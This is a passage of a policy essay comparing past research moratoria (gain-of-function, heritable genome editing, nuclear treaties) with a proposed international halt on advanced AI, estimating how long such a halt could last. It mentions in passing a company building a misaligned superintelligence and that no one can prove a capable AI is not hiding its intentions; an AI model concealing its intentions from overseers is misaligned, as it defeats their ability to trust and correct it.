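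The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that some researchers doubt any such assessment can settle the matter. Laboratories report accidents to different agencies or to nobody, and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that an escaped virus would kill 10 million people. If a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing it each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If the chance is one in a million, the toll is 10. Someone could reasonably ban the research on the first estimate and fund it on the second, and it is hard to tell from such incomplete accident records which estimate is closer. Defenders of the method reply that other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data.

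In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing proposals to create or use enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In response, NIH, part of the department, lifted the funding pause (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)). No other federal agency set up a similar review process. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some experts welcomed the framework but thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish dangerous results responsibly.

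### A policy that did not settle the question

The government had met its own condition for ending the moratorium, which required a policy but not agreement on the hard question. Under the framework, reviewers would decide that question one project at a time. This could have worked well, but people disagreed about which projects the reviewers should see.

The best-known dispute concerns a study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH had funded through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. Researchers put spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1 and found that the modified virus could infect human cells. Critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered the work and that officials should later have reviewed it under the framework. Defenders replied that WIV1 could already infect human cells, so it had gained no new ability. NIH reportedly concluded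 that neither the pause nor the framework applied. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, this technical disagreement over a definition became part of a bitter argument about the pandemic's origin.

In 2024 the US government wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The officials missed their deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

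The replacement came in July 2026, after more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. The ban covers research that has a substantial risk of producing one of them and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". If a project might do so but probably won't, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

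The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their own rules and the review system exists. The rules are due by January 2027, so this second pause will probably last at least twenty months. Even then, the ban will not cover privately funded work, which the policy's authors say would require a new law. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026) quotes a concern that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

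The 2014 pause therefore postponed the decision about whether to fund the research. In 2017 the government decided to fund it after careful review, and in 2026 it decided not to fund the most dangerous kind at all. The change seems to have resulted more from a pandemic and a new president than from better estimates of the risk. Reviewers still have to decide what counts as a significant negative consequence, and a later president could appoint reviewers who interpret the phrase differently.

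A condition that officials can meet on their own at least ensures that someone can end a pause. MIRI's draft treaty also ensures this, but neither arrangement requires anyone to solve the problem first.

### Heritable genome editing

The editing tool CRISPR made germline editing, also called heritable genome editing, much easier in the 2010s. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited children until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions.

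The summit's organizers asked national academies of science to keep an international discussion going, but they did not make anyone responsible for determining whether a consensus existed, or specify whether it had to be national or worldwide. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight, and did not require a societal consensus first. So within two years of the summit, a researcher could find respectable support for two different standards.

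In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose DNA he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The announcement coincided with the second international summit on human genome editing (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He spent three years in prison, and China changed its law. According to a talk summarized in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong 2025), he has since returned to gene-editing research without government support. The punishment may have deterred others, but it came after the births. Punishing violations afterward is tolerable when each one affects a few people, but it would be useless against a company that had already built a misaligned superintelligence.

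In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium. It would not be a permanent ban, as BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* explains, and the director of NIH supported it. They suggested about five years in which no country would allow edited births. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it took three steps:

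- It would announce its intention and discuss it with other countries for perhaps two years.
- It would evaluate openly whether the use was justified.
- It would establish that its own society broadly agreed.

The 2019 proposal fixed the main defect of the 2015 conditions by requiring each government to find out whether its own people agreed. It also dropped the requirement for worldwide consensus, so one permissive country could go ahead while others objected. Governments never adopted the proposal as an international agreement. If they had adopted it in 2019, its fixed five-year period would have ended in 2024.

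In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two other organizations called for a ten-year moratorium on human germline genome editing. ISCT (2025) cites the lack of evidence that editing is safe, the small number of cases that need it and the absence of a global ethical consensus. The call "has no legal force" (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*), but the organizations hope it will guide national legislatures.

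Companies have started work anyway. In 2025 two American startups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease, and said they would study its safety first. Denecke and Korpan's company has the more ambitious aim of raising intelligence. In November, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the three organizations' position and criticized commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal.

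In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026), Smith and Hunt argued against any use of the technique for "at least the next 10 years". That moratorium would last until at least 2036, a year after the ten-year one proposed in 2025 would end. They also want it to last until robust ethical, legal and global frameworks exist, which could take much longer. A ten-year moratorium has no fixed end date if supporters count ten years from each new call.

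### Has the consensus condition worked?

National laws are the main barrier to the birth of gene-edited babies. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such births. The United States has no permanent ban, but since late 2015 Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. Congress has to renew this restriction each year and has done so for a decade. A company could still look for a country with weaker rules.

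The safety condition has not been met either, so the consensus condition is not the only reason the moratorium has lasted eleven years. Base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA, still creates some mutations in human embryos while fixing others, according to a June 2026 news report listed by ISCT. A moratorium with only the safety condition would probably still be in force.

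The harder test will come if a company solves the safety problem. Experiments can show that a technique causes few unwanted mutations, but not that society approves of it. Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream* raises the question of how anyone would know that people were ready. Supporters could point to polls in a favorable country and opponents to religious objections elsewhere, and nobody would have the authority to decide between them. Most likely, one government would allow a trial on its own judgment and others would have to decide how to respond.

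Few people have a strong reason to demand an end to this moratorium, because most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Many more people and companies would lose something from a halt to AI, and they would press much harder for someone to declare that the consensus had been reached.

### The pauses compared

| Pause | Condition for lifting it | Who could decide | Main enforcement | Length |
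|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | The scientists at Asilomar, then NIH | Professional pressure, then research funding | 7 months |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Adoption of a new policy | The US government | Research funding | 3 years and 2 months |
| Gain-of-function research, 2025 | Agency rules and a working review system | The US government | Research funding | 19 months by December 2026 |
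| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Safety and broad societal consensus | Nobody internationally | National laws and professional pressure | 11 years by December 2026 |

Whether a moratorium had a named decision-maker explains much of the difference in how long the moratoria lasted, but Asilomar was also faster than the US government partly because its participants wanted to get back to work. Government officials lost little personally when they missed a deadline for a new policy. The members of an international AI body would also lose little by missing a deadline, and they would have a reason to prolong the halt if their jobs depended on it. Setting a fixed date for each review would help, provided the reviewers had to publish a decision.

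Enforcement through funding worked well for recombinant DNA because NIH paid for most of the research. It works less well for pathogens, since the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to a 2023 Gryphon Scientific estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites. It would hardly work at all for advanced AI, because private investors pay for most of the largest training runs. A government that stopped its own grants would mainly stop academics, including many who work on safety.

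## How long an open-ended halt could last

A halt to AI would be much harder to maintain than the moratorium on editing the genes of future children. Training would keep getting cheaper, inspectors would miss some chips, and over a few decades new leaders would replace the ones who signed.

### Cheaper training

A limit on compute gets weaker whenever somebody finds a more efficient way to train. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, which makes training almost three times as efficient each year. The MIRI draft sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. At Carlsmith's rate, a system that needs that much compute when the halt begins would need only 10²² FLOP after about four and a half years, unless governments had also stopped research into more efficient training. It would then fall below the draft's monitoring threshold, and an undeclared cluster of 16 H100 chips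 could train it in a week.

Scher and colleagues stress that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. The table shows how long three possible amounts would stay above the monitoring line. The last column uses the 95% confidence interval for the halving time, which runs from 5 to 14 months.

| Compute needed when the halt begins | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough | Range |
|---|---|---|
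| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.4 | 2.8–7.8 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.9 | 5.5–15.5 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 13.3 | 8.3–23 |

These figures assume that research continues at its recent pace. A halt would take away many of the researchers and most of the compute they use for experiments. If research ran at a quarter of its old speed, the 4.4 years in the first row would become almost 18. But people would still have today's models to help them, and METR's evidence suggests that AI has already roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic. At double speed, the 4.4 years would become 2.2.

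Governments could lower the limits as methods improve, and Carlsmith suggests planning for this from the start, but repeatedly lowering them would soon become impractical. If methods keep improving at the recent pace, the monitoring line would have to fall to 10²⁰ FLOP after four and a half years, which a single H100 can reach in a little over a day. After another four and a half years, the same chip would cross the line in about 17 minutes. Chips also get cheaper. One critic of long pauses noted that the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. The MIRI draft restricts chip design and manufacture to prevent this.

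The draft's ban on research is therefore at least as important as its ceiling on training, and much harder to enforce. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about enforcement inside one country, since governments already outlaw some weapons research, but checking another country is harder. American inspectors might confirm that China has built no new data centers and still miss a small state-backed team working on algorithms. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program at many sites for years, under a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective way to verify the ban. Governments that cannot check on each other may assume that the other side is still doing the research, and secretly do the same. Carlsmith considers surveillance thorough enough to rule this out much scarier than inspecting data centers.

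### Hidden chips

Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. In *Introducing Plan A*, they assume that a government puts the untraced 1.5% into a secret military project. They calculate that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself and gives its owner a decisive advantage.

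By Carlsmith's method, a project with 1.5% of the leader's compute would take about four years to match a leader that has stopped. Reaching an intelligence explosion would take longer, because the project would have to go far beyond that point.

The 98.5% may be optimistic. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan's own assessment of verification lists many essential systems that do not exist yet, and describes core work such as physical inspection as not started or not on track. If inspectors missed 10% of the chips, the hidden stock would be nearly seven times as large, but the time to catch up would fall only from four years to a little over two, because each doubling of the hidden stock saves the project just eight months.

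*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, the record of an informal online conversation, contains a gloomier guess. A contributor to Anima Labs who goes by the name antra is "pretty sure" that governments could not regulate training for more than three or four years before somebody defected. An AI can make money or plan strategy without anyone finding out about it, whereas a nuclear weapon deters other countries only once they know it exists. This is a good point, and it makes the history of arms control less reassuring. antra also expects that a serious threat of regulation would drive chips into a black market before inspectors arrived. The estimate of three or four years is only a hunch, although Carlsmith's calculation gives a similar figure.

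Countries outside the agreement could end the halt sooner. Scher and colleagues think that an American halt without China might gain about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not make others stop, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### New START and the Iran deal

Scott Alexander thinks Plan A's agreement is more likely to fall apart than to be defeated by a hidden project. He cites two nuclear weapons agreements.

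In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which limited their long-range nuclear forces. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over its invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Arms control that lasted about three decades is a good record, but both treaties had fixed terms, so the two governments had to negotiate a renewal or a successor whatever the state of their relations. In 2021 they extended New START two days before it would have lapsed. A treaty of unlimited duration, such as the MIRI draft, has no such deadlines, though a government can still leave it.

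The Iran deal failed much faster. In 2015 Iran accepted inspections and limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief, and the deal took effect in January 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then broke them one after another. The US Senate had never ratified the deal as a treaty, so a new president could leave it without anyone's approval.

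Better inspections would not have saved either agreement. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a government has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change. The United States may not accept a deal that shares American methods with China, and China may see a deal that preserves the American lead as an attempt to contain it. Even if negotiators found a compromise, later governments could reopen the dispute. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply much of the chip industry, would also have their own demands.

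Thirty years would include seven or eight American presidential elections. If each had a 10% chance of producing a president who would leave the agreement, the agreement would have a 48% chance of surviving seven elections. China does not have such elections, but a single leader there can also decide to leave.

Countries would be strongly tempted to leave an open-ended halt. A critic of long pauses compared keeping a halt in place to closing tax havens. Most governments would like to tax capital more effectively, but they have failed to close the havens because each government gains by undercutting the others. A country that broke an AI halt could gain far more. Companies would also press for a restart, and so might patients waiting for treatments that better AI could help find.

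Fear of AI may fade too. A halt that works will prevent the disasters that would remind people why they wanted it, and after twenty years many voters would be too young to remember the debate. Some opponents of an early pause worry that the public would then turn against AI safety altogether. One supporter predicted the opposite, that pausing once would make it much easier to pause again. The inspectors and legal precedents would at least still be in place. Both effects seem plausible, but there has never been a halt long enough to test them.

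### The odds of lasting

According to Friedman, AI 2040's analysis gives a 48% chance that its Plan A agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.3% a year. Plan A might be sturdier than a complete halt because people would be getting richer from AI while it lasted, but it might also be more fragile because AI would become capable enough to make cheating much more rewarding.

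The table illustrates how quickly a steady yearly risk of collapse adds up. If that risk is *p*, a halt lasts at least *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Length of halt | A plan that needs about this long | 2% a year | 5% a year | 6.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | The pause that Scher and colleagues think might substantially reduce the risk | 90% | 77% | 72% |
| 10 years | Plan A | 82% | 60% | 52% |
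| 20 years | ControlAI's ban | 67% | 36% | 27% |
| 30 years | Alignment research by a field of the present size, in the earlier illustration | 55% | 21% | 14% |
| 36–46 years | Enhanced humans who then solve alignment | 48–39% | 16–9% | 9–5% |

A halt would have an 80% chance of lasting 40 years only if the yearly risk of collapse were below about 0.6%. Few agreements that require their members to give up this much have had a risk that low.

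The yearly risk that the halt ends would not stay constant. Cheaper training and fading fear would raise it over time, while habit and experienced inspectors might lower it. Each year the halt lasted would also be evidence that the risk was low. Suppose that at the start, a yearly risk of 2% and one of 5% seem equally likely. If the halt is still in force after twenty years, the probability that the risk is 2% has risen from 50% to 65%. A government could therefore reasonably decline to count on forty years at the start and become more willing to do so later.

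An early collapse also does much more damage to some plans than to others. In the earlier illustration, the risk from superintelligence starts at 40% and halves with every ten years of alignment research. A 20-year halt that was certain to hold would reduce the risk to 10%. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse, the halt will probably fail before the 20 years are up, but the average risk when development resumes is still only about 19%, because the research done before a collapse still counts.

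Now suppose ordinary research cannot get the risk below 28%, but enhanced researchers would cut it to 5% after 40 years. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse, only 13% of halts would last 40 years, and the average risk would fall only to 25%. Even with a 2% yearly chance, it would fall only to 18%. MIRI's preferred plan therefore needs either an unusually durable halt or useful alignment research during it. Both calculations understate the danger of a collapse because they leave out the overhang.

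### Halts that never end

Some people are more afraid that a halt would never end. The critic of long pauses wrote in 2023 that governments quickly lift some moratoria, such as the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, and turn others into indefinite bans, as with human cloning, germline editing and the 1958 pause in nuclear testing. The critic estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no predictable end date.

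An open-ended halt could last indefinitely without anyone voting for a permanent ban. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Building a nuclear power plant is still legal in the United States, but regulators have tightened the rules so much that capacity has hardly grown since 1990. An AI halt might go the same way if governments demanded proof of safety, since nobody can yet prove that a capable AI is not hiding its intentions. The overhang would also grow every year, giving officials more reason to put off the restart. People who wanted to protect their jobs might support every extension.

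Moratoria don't divide cleanly into these two groups, however. The 1958 test pause collapsed before any treaty replaced it, and the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research again after lifting its first pause. The argument about proof is stronger than the historical one because it depends only on a government setting a condition that nobody can meet.

A halt could also become permanent for economic reasons. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay from late November, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances because chips improve and investors keep spending more on them. The spending depends on momentum. If a pause broke it, frightened investors might not come back, and a "pause probably equals an AI winter", with only the slow improvement of chips to end it. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate existential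 risk now.

The investment boom could well be hard to revive, but that gives more reason to expect a long delay than a permanent one. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million after 25 years, and funding it would no longer take a boom. Companies would also keep earning money from existing models during the halt. Only a government that stopped chips from improving, or kept policing training after it had become cheap, could make the halt permanent.

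Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little danger that a halt would last for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a burning person refusing to let anyone put out the fire, for fear of never being warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will not forget about it, and they will be as able to choose as people are now. This seems mostly right about incentives but is less convincing about institutions, because Germans did not forget nuclear power either, and they still kept their plants shut.

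Some supporters of a halt would welcome the chance to make it permanent. Alexander's preferred plan in *Against SURA* (2026) includes a pause that people either use for research or "fortify" so that it can last indefinitely. Carlsmith doubts that enforcement could ever be good enough for an indefinite halt, and the critic of long pauses thought one might eventually require a world government and a global police state. Many governments would probably prefer to accept the risks of AI long before it came to that.

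A permanent ban could also collapse in practice, with the law still in force while secret projects ignored it. antra expects both that politics would make a pause almost impossible to lift and that somebody would start breaking it within a few years. In that case, the first system built after the halt would come from whoever was best at evading inspectors.

### Would an exit plan make a halt more stable?

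antra adds that governments can see in advance that nobody will be able to lift the pause. A government that wants advanced AI eventually, and expects the halt to offer no legal way to get it, has a reason to start cheating early. A credible exit plan would give it a reason to wait.

Carlsmith's two-country model shows how this could work. Suppose country A values a world it leads at 1, a shared world at 0.7, a world its rival leads at 0.3, and extinction at 0. These values are invented, but the extinction risks are the ones Carlsmith uses.

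| What happens | Value to country A |
|---|---|
| A breaks the halt and builds superintelligence first | 50% × 1 = 0.5 |
| The halt lasts until a safe joint exit | 90% × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| The halt collapses into an even race | Average of 0.5 and 40% × 0.3, or 0.31 |

A does better by staying if it thinks the halt has at least a 59% chance of reaching the exit. With a 5% yearly risk of collapse, an exit ten years away has a 60% chance, which is just enough. An exit twenty years away has a 36% chance, so A does better by breaking the halt now. Its rival can do the same calculation, and each country's doubts give the other more reason to leave. A plan that brings the exit closer, or makes the halt look more likely to last that long, could therefore prevent the collapse that both sides fear.

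The model assumes that A would certainly win if it cheated, which makes cheating look better than it is. It also assigns no value to the years spent in the halt. A government that is satisfied with the present world and would rate its indefinite continuation above 0.5 would keep the halt even with no foreseeable exit.

Fear alone could sustain an open-ended halt. Carlsmith acknowledges, after an objection from Thomas Larsen, that a demand to "just shut it all down" is simpler than one with an exit plan and may be closer to what many supporters want. Some of them worry about jobs or dislike AI altogether, and would not support a treaty meant to end in superintelligence. But one person who had just finished a course on AI safety thought a pause would be a "complete non-starter" without a framework specifying which conditions trigger which actions. An exit plan would probably gain some supporters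 and lose others, and nobody seems to have measured which group is larger.

Setting a specific condition for ending the halt also invites lobbying. If development can resume once researchers pass a certain test, companies with idle data centers will press officials to choose an easy test and then to announce that researchers have passed it. Requiring both the American and Chinese governments to agree would make this harder, unless companies in both countries wanted the same thing. A vague condition does not remove the pressure and may even be easier to exploit, because a government can declare "broad scientific consensus" without publishing any test results.

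Fixed dates have a different weakness, which is that a country can simply wait for them to pass. Some limits in the Iran deal were due to expire after ten or fifteen years regardless of how Iran behaved, and Trump called these expiry dates "totally unacceptable" when he withdrew, partly for this reason. A plan that allowed development to resume only after a safety test would not have this weakness, although it could still set dates for reviewing the evidence.

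The most serious objection is that preparing to resume also prepares a country to cheat. The Soviet Union spent much of the nuclear test pause preparing for new tests before the pause collapsed in 1961. Under the Iran deal, Iran kept about 6,000 centrifuges installed and put some 13,000 more into storage, so it could expand enrichment quickly once the deal failed. A halt that ends with AI systems solving alignment needs skilled engineers, strong models and a great many chips, all of which would also help a government cheat. The investment collapse that worries wolajacy would make both restarting and cheating harder.

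Plan A tries to solve this by making each side's new data centers easy for the other to destroy, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman thinks this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear missiles on submarines can survive a surprise attack, so their owners don't have to rush to launch them. But exposed data centers would tempt each side to seize or destroy the other's first, perhaps after a false alarm. Keeping fewer chips would reduce the danger but slow research.

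An exit plan seems likely to help a halt of about ten years, because governments could believe in the exit and would have some reason to wait for it. It would do much less for a halt of forty years, which would have to rely mostly on fear or habit because few leaders would plan around an event that far away. Friedman recommends building up to a large agreement through narrow obligations, limited inspections and reversible concessions, backed by domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Carlsmith's gates could work similarly. A government that had already seen one modest increase in capability approved on time would have more reason to expect the next than any treaty text could give it.
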